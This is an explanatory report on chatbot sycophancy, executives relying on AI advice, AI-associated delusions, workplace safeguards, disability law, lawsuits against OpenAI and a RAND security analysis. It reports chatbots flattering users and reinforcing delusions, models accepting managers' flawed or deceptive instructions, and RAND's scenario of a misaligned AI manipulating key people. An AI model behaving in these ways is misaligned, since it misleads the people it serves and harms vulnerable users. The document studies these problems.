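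Staff often keep quiet about their concerns. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published a study of 40 employees they had interviewed, and 85 percent had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The consultant behind Ludicity claims that employees who are honest about failing AI projects soon lose their jobs, as do executives who tell the press about such failures. This is one man's impression of his industry, but it would be awkward to bring such news to a leader who has staked their reputation on AI.

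Few people can make a senior person produce evidence. A chief executive answers to a board that may meet only a few times a year, and a founder who controls the votes may answer to nobody. If leaders ask a chatbot for analysis they used to ask staff for, fewer employees could see a plan before it is final. Wooldridge (2025), in *How AI Will Feed Bosses’ Most Toxic Instincts*, asks whether companies will use AI to strengthen senior managers or to free front-line workers, and suspects that most will make the wrong choice.

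Seniority can also protect people. Large companies have finance departments, lawyers and auditors who may question an odd instruction. A chief executive who talked to a chatbot for 14 hours a day, as Brooks did, would also miss meetings, and colleagues would probably notice. Nobody has measured whether these protections outweigh the dangers.

### Power and advice-taking

The most relevant experiments come from See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*. The researchers expected power to make people more confident in their own judgement and therefore less willing to take advice. Other research gave some reason to doubt this, because it suggested that powerful people pay close attention to information that serves their goals, as good advice does.

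| Study | Participants | How the researchers assessed or created power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 people about to start business school, most still in full-time work | Participants rated their own authority over pay, hiring and decisions | Colleagues rated the more powerful as slightly less open to advice |
| 2 | 63 undergraduates | Participants rated their general influence over others | Those who felt powerful moved less towards an adviser's answers |
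| 3 | 254 adults | Participants wrote about a time when they had power or lacked it | Weight on advice was 0.19 with high power and 0.28 with low power |
| 4 | 126 undergraduates | Same as in study 3 | Weight on advice was 0.19 with high power and 0.25 with low power |

In the last three studies, participants estimated university tuition fees or the value of coins in a jar, saw another person's estimates and could then revise their own. See and colleagues measured how far they moved:

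weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the chief operating officer expects a 12 percent saving and an adviser expects none, a weight of 0.28 would bring her down to 8.6 percent and a weight of 0.19 only to 9.7 percent. Both are far from the 6 percent she would reach by weighting the two opinions equally. People generally take too little advice, and power made this somewhat worse.

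In the third study, participants made their first estimates before writing about having or lacking power, so the writing could not have affected the quality of those estimates. Those who recalled having power were still more confident in their estimates, at 4.32 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.90 for those who recalled lacking it. A third group, who wrote about their recent meals, resembled the low-power group, which suggests that feeling powerful raised confidence, rather than that feeling powerless lowered it.

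The evidence that power made people less accurate is weaker. In the fourth study, the high-power group's final estimates of tuition were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group. If power had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 9 percent of the time, which is above the usual cutoff of 5 percent.

These studies also provide little evidence about how bosses treat their staff. See and colleagues excluded ratings by direct reports from the first study, and the advisers in the others were peers. Writing about power for a few minutes is a poor proxy for running a company for ten years. Tost et al. (2012) proposed that power leads people to discount even expert advice, which would matter more to a company whose engineers are trying to stop a bad plan.

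Powerful people's tendency to discount advice may not protect them from a sycophantic chatbot, because it mostly repeats the user's own view. If the chief operating officer says 12 percent and the chatbot agrees, she has no difference to discount, and the formula for weight on advice can't be applied because it would divide by zero. She still discounts the people who disagree with her. The chatbot's agreement may also make her more confident, and in these studies more confident people took less advice. None of the experiments tested powerful people using a sycophantic chatbot.

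Some leaders seem to trust a chatbot more than their staff even when it isn't just repeating their views. In *Does your boss have AI brain?*, an anonymous marketer describes a boss who ignored his team's expertise and wanted summaries from Microsoft's Copilot instead. The team began putting its own summaries into fake Copilot chats so that he would listen. If the story is true, he resisted advice only when it came from people who worked for him.

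### Executive hubris

In a 1997 study of hubris, or excessive pride and confidence, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick examined 106 large corporate takeovers. Chief executives paid more above the market price when their companies had recently done well, when the press had praised them, and when they earned much more than their next most senior colleague. These links were stronger where the board was less able to supervise the chief executive.

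In 2008 Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they held on to share options that were already worth a lot. Cashing some in is usually wiser, because an executive paid partly in options already has much of his wealth tied to one company. They found that the overconfident executives had 65 percent higher odds of making an acquisition.

These studies predate chatbots, so they did not test whether praise from a chatbot has the same effect as praise from a newspaper. Successful companies attract admiring articles and can also afford to overpay, so press praise may not have caused the high prices. Still, the takeover study is a reason to take flattery of executives seriously, and to expect it to do more harm where nobody supervises them closely. Chatbots can also praise a chief executive every evening, without the wait for a journalist to write an admiring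 article.

In 2009, the British politician and doctor David Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a "hubris syndrome", a condition that develops in leaders who hold great power for years with little restraint, and that usually fades when they lose that power. They based it on the biographies of American presidents and British prime ministers. Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 recognises it as a diagnosis, and many of its proposed signs, such as excessive confidence in one's own judgement, describe a personality rather than a loss of contact with reality.

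### Executives forecasting a share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for the chip maker Nvidia, whose shares had risen steeply. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each first made a private forecast of the price one month later. Some then discussed the question with peers, and others consulted ChatGPT.

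Unlike most studies of sycophancy, one study asked experienced decision-makers a business question with a correct answer. They made a forecast, then revised it after either using ChatGPT or talking to peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

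Sycophancy is not the most likely explanation. If ChatGPT had simply agreed with each forecast, the average forecast would have stayed about the same, but it rose. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation. It found that language models expect recent share-price trends to continue, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. It also found that the models are too optimistic and give ranges that are too narrow. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that models show these biases even though they can explain them, and that better prompts help only modestly. An executive can therefore get bad advice from a chatbot even when it isn't simply agreeing with him.

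The accuracy result also depends on how one company's shares performed. If Nvidia had soared in the following month, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. Every participant was a manager or executive, so the experiment cannot show that they were more susceptible than junior staff. Both groups changed their forecasts after consultation, so the participants were willing to take advice.

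### Chatbots given flawed instructions by managers

A chatbot can also turn a leader's bad premise into a plan. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) tested this in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, a study of four models using 30 invented business scenarios. For the sycophancy test, they added a different flaw to each of three scenarios.

One scenario defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to end global loneliness as 100 users in the first month. Another called for moving half of a company's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100 percent. In the third, the model was told to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline.

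| Flaw | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal that does not fit the strategy | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Impossible target | Weakly challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Order to deceive | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

Of the 12 replies, five accepted the flaw, one noticed it but tried to comply anyway, and six challenged it openly. When ordered to deceive, DeepSeek proposed to "fire the entire night shift team". The test used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so we cannot use the results to rank the models, all of which date from 2025. The models accepted the odd goal most often and the dishonest order least, which makes sense. A real executive is more likely to give a chatbot a poorly chosen goal than an order to lie.

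The rest of the study concerned ambiguity, such as a demand for a "highly effective" plan that doesn't say what counts as effective. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at spotting such gaps, identifying 95.6 percent. It then wrote decisions for three versions of each of the 30 scenarios, in which management experts had filled in none, some or all of the gaps. Claude scored the decisions from 1 to 5. Filling in every gap raised the score for obeying the stated constraints from 3.15 to 4.53, but did not significantly change how practical the decisions seemed. A manager therefore cannot tell from a plan's clear, confidently worded steps whether the chatbot understood the problem.

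Sixteen practising managers also rated a sample of ten decisions, to check Claude's scoring. Their ratings averaged 4.58 out of 5, compared with Claude's 3.53, and the gap was largest on whether the decisions obeyed the constraints. The managers may have been too easily impressed or Claude too strict, and the study cannot show which. It also didn't test whether any manager would have acted on the bad advice.

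### Levie's argument about chief executives

Aaron Levie of Box posted on 24 May 2026 that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis", according to TechSpot. He reasoned that they are far from "the last mile of work", the checking and fixing that makes an AI system's output usable for a business. An executive who uses AI to prototype a product or generate a contract does not have to review the code before release, verify the contract's terms or connect it to the company's earlier contracts. They see the good first result and overlook "the next 10 or 20 things" that have to happen.

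Those later steps matter because errors accumulate. For illustration, suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, gets each step right 90 percent of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes. It will complete 10 steps without an error about 35 percent of the time, and 20 steps about 12 percent of the time. An executive who sees only the first step will see it succeed 90 percent of the time and may plan staffing on that basis.

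Levie may be describing over-optimism rather than delusion. Wilkins, in *Influential Tech Founder Says His Peers Are Suffering From Mass AI Psychosis*, suggests the term "organizational blindness" for leaders who lose touch with work on the ground, and contrasts this with the case of the OpenAI investor who wrote of a hidden network. Levie's remedy supports this reading. Angelo (2026), in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering*, reports that Levie advises chief executives to use AI "a ton" until they appreciate both its benefits and the work it requires. That is sensible advice for someone who has only seen demonstrations, but it could be dangerous for someone in a delusional spiral. Levie does not oppose the technology, and TechSpot notes that he promotes AI agents and invests in AI companies.

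A second reply is that leaders who do the work themselves see the failures. Angelo cites a survey by the AI company Rev in which heavy users ran into three times as many made-up answers as other users, though people who ask more questions will see more errors. Some bosses have also responded to evidence by reversing policies that went badly. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the chief executive of a recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them.

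The evidence on distance is mixed. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reports an analysis of workplace reviews on Glassdoor, in which people at director level or above wrote about AI most positively. That fits Levie's argument, but software engineers, who work very close to the details, were also positive overall. Senior people may also like AI because it saves them money or poses less of a threat to their jobs.

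Many executives do not seem dazzled by AI. In a survey covered by Tangermann (2026) in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, more than 90 percent of executives said AI had had no impact on employment, and almost as many said it had had none on productivity. But Angelo cites a study by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Among those that had tried out AI or other autonomous technology, 80 percent reported cutting staff, whether or not the technology was paying off. The two surveys asked different groups of executives, so they need not conflict. Companies that cut staff without seeing a return may be badly managed, or may be using AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted, but neither requires a false belief about AI.

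The third reply is that AI agents have improved quickly since Levie wrote and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the example above, raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 99 percent would raise the chance of completing all 20 steps from 12 to 82 percent. An executive who expected this improvement in May was more reasonable than critics thought, at least for software. But someone still has to check the contract before it goes out, and a forecast based on a few impressive demonstrations can come true by luck.

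"Uniquely" is the hardest part of Levie's claim to defend, because he doesn't compare executives with other people who are far from the last stage of the work, such as investors, ministers and journalists. His argument plausibly explains why executives might overestimate AI, but it isn't relevant to delusions.

### Workers' accounts of managers led by chatbots

Futurism interviewed several employees for a report of 29 June 2026, which Stenlund (2026) summarised the next day in *"AI-galna" chefer får anställda att säga upp sig* for the Swedish news site Realtid. A lawyer at an American legal technology company said that its chief executive first used ChatGPT to write emails and internal messages. He then required all staff to use it and to discuss ideas with it before meetings or before approaching him. Later, the lawyer said, the company used AI to decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss.

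Employees said the company's direction changed from week to week with the chatbot's recommendations. One said the boss announced that ChatGPT had told him medical malpractice was the world's most common cause of death, so the company would now offer services for that. After further conversations, he decided bankruptcy cases were a better choice. The malpractice claim is false, since heart disease kills far more people, and anyone in the meeting could have checked it in a minute.

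A former sales manager and an IT worker gave similar accounts of bosses who used AI to analyse sales calls, assess staff and confirm decisions they had already made, and who gave its recommendations more weight than objections from employees or customers. Several interviewees said they eventually left their jobs, at least one entirely because of the AI use.

These accounts deserve some weight but not much. The witnesses are anonymous, some had left unhappily, and the summary includes neither the bosses' side nor the chats. Employees may also blame a chatbot for decisions that a changeable boss would have made anyway. But the legal technology company had shared accounts, so employees could read the boss's conversations and sometimes see personnel decisions coming. A witness who had read the chats would know more than one who had only guessed why someone was dismissed.

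Other anonymous stories are even harder to check. In November 2026 a reader told the advice column *Help Me Hera* (Bird, 2026) that their boss had made Claude compulsory for almost everything and now communicated with staff only through it. Nobody has verified the letter, and its writer, a self-described "AI hater", is not a neutral witness.

A survey suggests that the milder forms of this behaviour are common. The law firm Proskauer reports that about 60 percent of 1,342 managers surveyed for the website ResumeBuilder relied on AI for decisions about the people they supervised, including raises and dismissals. Twenty percent let it decide without human input often or all the time. The 60 percent could include both managers who have a chatbot draft a performance review and managers who have it choose whom to dismiss, and the answers were self-reported.

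People may also rely on AI too much because it lets them avoid responsibility. Fortune (2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group study in which people who worked with AI tools presented as "employees" tended to shift accountability to the tools. A manager who says the chatbot chose whom to dismiss may be trying to avoid blame, and may not trust the chatbot's judgment.

### Telling over-reliance from delusion

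Whether a manager is deluded or relying too much on AI depends less on how often they use it than on what they believe and how they respond when that belief turns out to be wrong.

| Question | Over-reliance or over-optimism | False conviction without diagnosed illness | Possible delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the belief? | AI gives good advice or will save a lot of money | A particular plan or discovery is right when it is not | Often a special mission, a hidden plot or a chatbot with a message for the believer |
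| Do others share it? | Often, including competitors and investors | Sometimes, after some persuasion | No, or only people drawn in by the believer |
| What happens after a failed test? | The person blames the rollout, but results can change the plan | The person finds excuses, but can name a test that would settle the matter | The failure becomes further proof |
| What if the chatbot reverses its answer? | The person follows the new answer | The person may reopen the question | The person explains the reversal away |

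One question is not enough for a diagnosis, and a person can move from one column to another. Little sleep, racing speech or a sudden change in behaviour would also raise concern about mania, whatever the person believes.

By these criteria, the head of the legal technology company was relying too much on AI. If his employees are right, he changed his strategy whenever ChatGPT gave him a new idea, so his beliefs changed too easily to be delusions. The same is true of the executives Levie describes. Over-reliance can still do more damage than a delusion. A deluded recruiter may lose three weeks and some of his savings, while a chief executive with no illness can dismiss hundreds of people because of a bad answer.

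The content of a belief is a less reliable sign of delusion when the person who holds it is powerful. A recruiter who thinks an intelligence agency is watching him is probably wrong, but the head of a defence company who thinks so may be right. Founders routinely tell investors they will change the world, and a few of them do. A worried colleague would learn more by asking the person what evidence would change their mind than by judging how grand the idea sounds.

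## What employers and institutions can do

Suppose a senior analyst at an insurance company asks to address the board. For two weeks he has slept about three hours a night and spent the rest of the night talking to a chatbot. He says he has found a formula that predicts a year ahead which regions will suffer heavy storm losses, and the chatbot has called it the greatest advance in the history of insurance. He wants $20 million and six staff by Friday, before a competitor finds it too.

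The board needs to check separately whether the formula works and whether the analyst is well, because a worthless idea isn't proof of illness and someone in a manic episode can have a good one. The company should test the formula even if he is ill, and ask about his health even if the formula passes. Hardly anyone has studied workplace safeguards against AI-associated delusions, so most of the evidence comes from research on other problems.

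### Checking the claim

The analyst hasn't noticed that the chatbot tested his formula on weather records that meteorologists had revised after each storm season, so the formula's "forecasts" relied on information nobody had at the time. An outside actuary with no stake in the result could test the formula using only the figures available before each season. She would find that it does no better than the company's existing model.

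Such a review might take two weeks and cost $40,000. If only one in ten proposals like this works, a company that funds ten of them at $20 million each will waste $180 million. A reviewer who caught only half the failures would save $90 million for $400,000 in fees. She would also delay the good proposal and might wrongly reject it, so a company should let people appeal with new evidence.

The review should come before the company commits money or staff. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. Nobody has tested whether outside review can end a delusional spiral, though Joe Alary gave up his theory of physics after programmers examined his files. Even if the analyst kept believing in his formula, the review would protect the company's money.

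A quicker check is to give the claim to a chatbot in a fresh session, presented as a stranger's work. A colleague should write the request, switch off memory and ask for the most likely ways the method could be wrong. Some evidence supports hiding whose idea it is. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots gave more positive feedback on an argument when users said they had written it or liked it. A neutral question in a new chat also helped Brooks, but that is one case.

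In the analyst's case, a fresh session might spot the revised weather records if given the data files, but would probably miss them if given only his summary. The colleague could also submit five old proposals that the company knows failed. If the chatbot approves of all five, its approval of the new one means very little. The check takes very little effort, but it risks putting confidential data into an outside product, and a favourable answer doesn't replace the actuary's review.

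The chair could also name someone to argue against the proposal. A finance director doesn't need to understand storms to ask why the money has to arrive by Friday, who else has run the code and what result would prove the formula wrong. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that assigned criticism of this kind led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. However, experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001 suggest that people who sincerely disagree stimulate better thinking than people playing a role, so the chair should choose someone with real doubts if possible. The task should rotate, because it can turn into a ritual or give one person a reputation for obstruction.

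Finally, anyone proposing a major decision could record which figures, code and arguments came from a chatbot and who checked them. The analyst's record would show that the chatbot had helped devise the formula, written the test and interpreted the result, and that no other person had run the test. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that people think more self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to well-informed people whose views they don't know. A record is therefore less likely to help if the analyst fills it in after making up his mind.

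These records should cover decisions, not every conversation. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves workers' performance, but found that it increases their stress. An employee who knows managers read the company's chat logs can also switch to a personal account, where nobody at work will see a problem developing. Privacy is an obstacle for developers too. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers who studied delusional chat logs want new standards for flagging sensitive conversations and clear rules for escalating a crisis.

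### Noticing that someone may be unwell

The analyst's colleagues might have noticed a change before he reached the boardroom. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report*, which draws on an analysis by the psychiatrist Adrian Preda, groups the warning signs under thought, mood, behaviour and sleep. Olisaeloka and colleagues advise clinicians to ask patients what they use the chatbot for, how much they trust it, and whether heavy use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or stress. Nobody has measured how well these clinicians' suggestions identify people at work who need help.

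| Sign | Ordinary explanation | More worrying version |
|---|---|---|
| Little sleep | A deadline or a new baby | He sleeps three hours and says he no longer needs more |
| Secrecy | A patent or a confidential deal | He says colleagues are spying on him |
| Urgency | A real closing date | Disaster will follow if nobody acts, but he can't say why |
| Sense of mission | Pride in the work | He alone was chosen to do it |
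| Rejection of colleagues | They have misunderstood the idea | Every objection proves that they are jealous or part of a plot |

A change from the person's usual behaviour matters more than any single sign. Someone who has always sent emails at 4 a.m. is less of a concern than someone who started last week. Lost sleep deserves particular attention because it can cause symptoms as well as signal them. Flavie Waters and colleagues reviewed 21 studies in 2018 and found that people kept awake for several days progressed from distorted perceptions to hallucinations and delusions.

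The signs would still produce many false alarms. Suppose five people in a company of 10,000 are having an episode, and managers trained to look for these signs identify four of them. If the managers also flag 2 percent of everyone else, they will wrongly flag about 200 people, and only about one in 50 of those flagged will be ill. That error rate may be acceptable if a manager just asks kindly how the person is sleeping, but not if the manager puts a note in their personnel file.

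Employers can also misuse concerns about mental health to silence an employee. In 2009 New York police officers took a colleague, Adrian Schoolcraft, to a hospital against his will after he reported that his precinct was manipulating crime figures. The hospital kept him in its psychiatric ward for six days. An internal police investigation later supported much of what he had reported, and the city paid $600,000 to settle his lawsuit. An employee who uses AI to analyse the company's accounts and finds fraud may seem secretive, urgent and distrustful of colleagues, as a deluded employee might.

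A worried manager should write down what she saw ("he sent 60 messages between midnight and five") and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Someone the employee has accused or criticised shouldn't handle the concern, and the company should separately investigate any allegation the employee has made. The board should decide in advance who will speak to the chief executive if he or she shows signs of delusion. This advice is reasonable, but no trials have tested it.

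### Talking to the person and getting help

The analyst's manager should speak to him soon and in private, so that he doesn't have to defend the formula in front of others. She could use LEAP (listen, empathise, agree, partner), an approach the psychologist Xavier Amador developed for relatives and clinicians of people who don't believe they are ill. She would first ask the analyst to explain the discovery, then repeat it back to check that she has understood. She might then say that dealing with this alone for two weeks must have been exhausting.

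The "agree" step means finding facts or goals that both people accept, without endorsing the belief. The manager and the analyst might agree that he has hardly slept and that the formula will need to convince people who have never met him. As partners, they could plan for him to see a doctor about his sleep while the actuary runs her test. If he asks whether she believes in the formula, she can say that she has doubts but may be wrong, and that she doesn't want to argue about it.

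LEAP draws on motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change. Researchers have tested motivational interviewing in many trials, mainly on drinking and drug use. There is much less evidence for LEAP itself, and its use by managers is only reasonable advice. A manager who does it badly could sound like the chatbot, repeating the analyst's words and sympathising with him. She has to go further and arrange the independent test and the medical appointment.

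If the analyst talks about suicide, threatens anyone or seems unable to look after himself, she should call emergency services and not leave him alone. In less urgent cases, she can offer to arrange an appointment and, if he agrees, pass on what she has observed. For a first response, the American Psychiatric Association advises making sure the person is safe, getting a clinical assessment and pausing harmful exposure to AI. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend limits on chatbot use, more sleep, less drug and alcohol use, and more support from other people.

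Some of this advice has good evidence from research outside AI. In a 2017 trial of 3,755 students with insomnia, Daniel Freeman and colleagues found that online sleep therapy also slightly reduced paranoia and hallucinations. A 2018 meta-analysis of ten trials by Christoph Correll and colleagues found that specialised early treatment for psychosis led to fewer hospital stays and more involvement in work or study than usual care. Nobody has yet tested whether stopping chatbot use speeds recovery. Some people have gone straight back to using chatbots. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleges that ChatGPT tried to draw him back into his delusions when he logged in days after nearly dying by suicide (Ars Technica, *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus*, 2026). Employers can suspend a work account but usually have no control over a personal one.

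### Relief from duties and return to work

While the doctor assesses him, the analyst should not be able to move money, sign contracts or write to clients on the company's behalf. This may be justified even if he turns out not to be ill. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people limited to six hours of sleep or less a night for two weeks performed about as badly on some tests by the end as people who had not slept for one or two nights. They were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined.

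Nobody has tested whether removing someone's authority prevents harm in these episodes. Removing the analyst's authority has clear drawbacks, since he may lose status and may take the decision as proof that the company wants to steal his formula. The manager can reduce both problems by keeping him on full pay, setting a date to review the decision and telling colleagues only who is covering his work.

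Chesterton's setback suggests that returning too soon also carries risks, although her account comes from a legal complaint. The best evidence on returning to work concerns depression. A 2020 Cochrane review by Karen Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues found that people had fewer days of sick leave when they received help with their work as well as clinical treatment. For the analyst, such help might mean shorter days, no night work, a second signature on large decisions for three months and a colleague he can call if he stops sleeping.

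An analyst returning to work should decide with his clinician whether and how to use AI. Ms. A chose to use ChatGPT only for work, while Brooks gave up ChatGPT but kept using its competitors. A total ban could make the analyst's job impossible or reveal his illness to his whole team. In his first week back, the company shouldn't ask him to go through his old chatbot conversations for an internal inquiry. Lines needed six months before he was ready to read his.

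### Disability law and compulsory AI

Many employers now expect staff to use chatbots, which creates a problem for someone who has had a chatbot-reinforced delusion. Ontario's Human Rights Code requires employers to accommodate people with disabilities when workplace rules would disadvantage them. In October 2025, Canadian Lawyer's *AI psychosis prompts calls for workplace accommodations* reported that Randy Ai, a Toronto employment lawyer who represents Brooks in an employment matter, argues that "AI psychosis" should count as a disability. On his argument, Brooks, for example, could ask for a plan that lets him work "the old way".

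Ai points out that Ontario human rights law recognises mental illness and addiction, and that some people have reported becoming addicted to chatbots. He says he knows of no lawsuit that has used this argument. Brooks says employers encourage people to use the tools as much as possible without telling them to check the output, limit their hours or watch for effects on their mental health.

The argument is strongest for someone with a recognised diagnosis, who probably doesn't need a new category. An employee with bipolar disorder could ask to avoid all-night chatbot work, just as he might ask to avoid night shifts. The argument is harder to make for someone who was never diagnosed, or who fears an episode but has not had one. Ontario employers can also refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, which might apply if nearly all of a job is supervising AI.

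Other countries have similar duties, but their definitions of disability differ. None of the laws below mentions AI-associated delusions.

| Law | Definition of disability | Someone who recovers after a three-week episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario Human Rights Code | Includes mental disorders, past or presumed | Probably covered if the episode was a mental disorder |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | An impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, even if now in remission | Covered if bipolar disorder is in remission; uncertain after a single short episode |
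| UK Equality Act 2010 | A substantial effect on daily life that lasts, or is likely to last, at least a year | Covered mainly if the effects are likely to recur |
| Australia's Disability Discrimination Act 1992 | Includes disorders affecting "perception of reality", past or possible in future | Probably covered if the episode was a disorder |

The Australian definition comes closest to what Ai wants, because it can include a disability that someone may develop later. In the United States, an employer can require a current employee to have a medical examination only if it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An odd theory about storms would not normally justify one, but serious errors in work that affects other people's safety might.

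### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The lawsuits so far are against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, not employers who ask people to use it. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

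In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court brought twelve cases together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases include Brooks's suit (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). One court can now handle trial preparation and the questions the cases share, including whether GPT-4o was a defective product. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, along with a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). No decision has been reported on whether ChatGPT caused the plaintiffs' injuries.

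The plaintiffs rely on product liability law, so the courts may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Someone injured by a defective product can often win without proving that the maker was careless, but someone harmed by a service usually has to prove it. The courts may also have to decide whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's replies, and whether Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers text that the company's own model wrote. Even if the plaintiffs win on these points, they must still prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, which is difficult when lost sleep, drugs or an emerging illness could also explain it.

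Other cases are going ahead separately. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, ruling that the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes what is reportedly the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people.

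The number of suits grew sharply in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in a single week. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Many of their claims resemble ones that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

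If a court ruled ChatGPT defective, an employer who required staff to use it might find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. For now, an employer's clearest legal duties come from disability and workplace safety law.

### What the attorneys general demanded

Five of those eight states had already signed a joint warning to the industry. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Inside Investigator reports that they complained of a rise in "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned of possible civil and criminal prosecution. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the main demands as robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. The companies had until 16 January 2026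 to commit to changes.

The letter's signatories argued that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks and avoid marketing defective products, though the letter itself did not create new law. They also argued that flattering or delusional replies may be "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, as the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) explains.

Of the three demands, warnings are the least promising, since labels did little to reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence in the experiment described earlier. Testing and recall act on the chatbot itself. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update was in effect a recall, and it took about a day once the company decided on it. The attorneys general were mainly concerned with children and other vulnerable people, but a safer model would also help an analyst who doesn't think of himself as vulnerable.

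### RAND's analysis of the security risk

A delusion could do more harm if the person who held it controlled weapons, secrets or essential services. The American research organisation RAND examined this risk in December 2025. It found 49 documented cases of what it calls AI-induced psychosis, about half of them in people with earlier mental health conditions, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. According to a summary of RAND's *Manipulating Minds*, the evidence is too sparse and uneven for confident estimates of how common such cases are or what causes them.

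RAND considers it most plausible that chatbots will reinforce delusions by accident, in a limited number of people who mostly have no influence over national security. That fits the lack of public cases among serving officials. RAND is more worried that a hostile state, or a future AI system with badly misaligned goals, could deliberately target a few people whose impaired judgement would matter. It also expects such a campaign to face serious obstacles, because many people would not be susceptible, AI companies would probably notice, and it is hard to turn a false belief into a particular action.

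The recommendations include asking patients about heavy chatbot use, publishing the results of safety tests, and including this kind of threat in government exercises. RAND also proposes training in "cognitive resilience" for people in sensitive positions who have no history of psychosis. This training is the least certain to help, because knowing how chatbots work did not protect Ms. A. Requiring a second person to approve critical decisions does not depend on anyone recognising their own delusion, and it would also guard against bribery, exhaustion and ordinary mistakes. The second person should decide without relying on the same chatbot.
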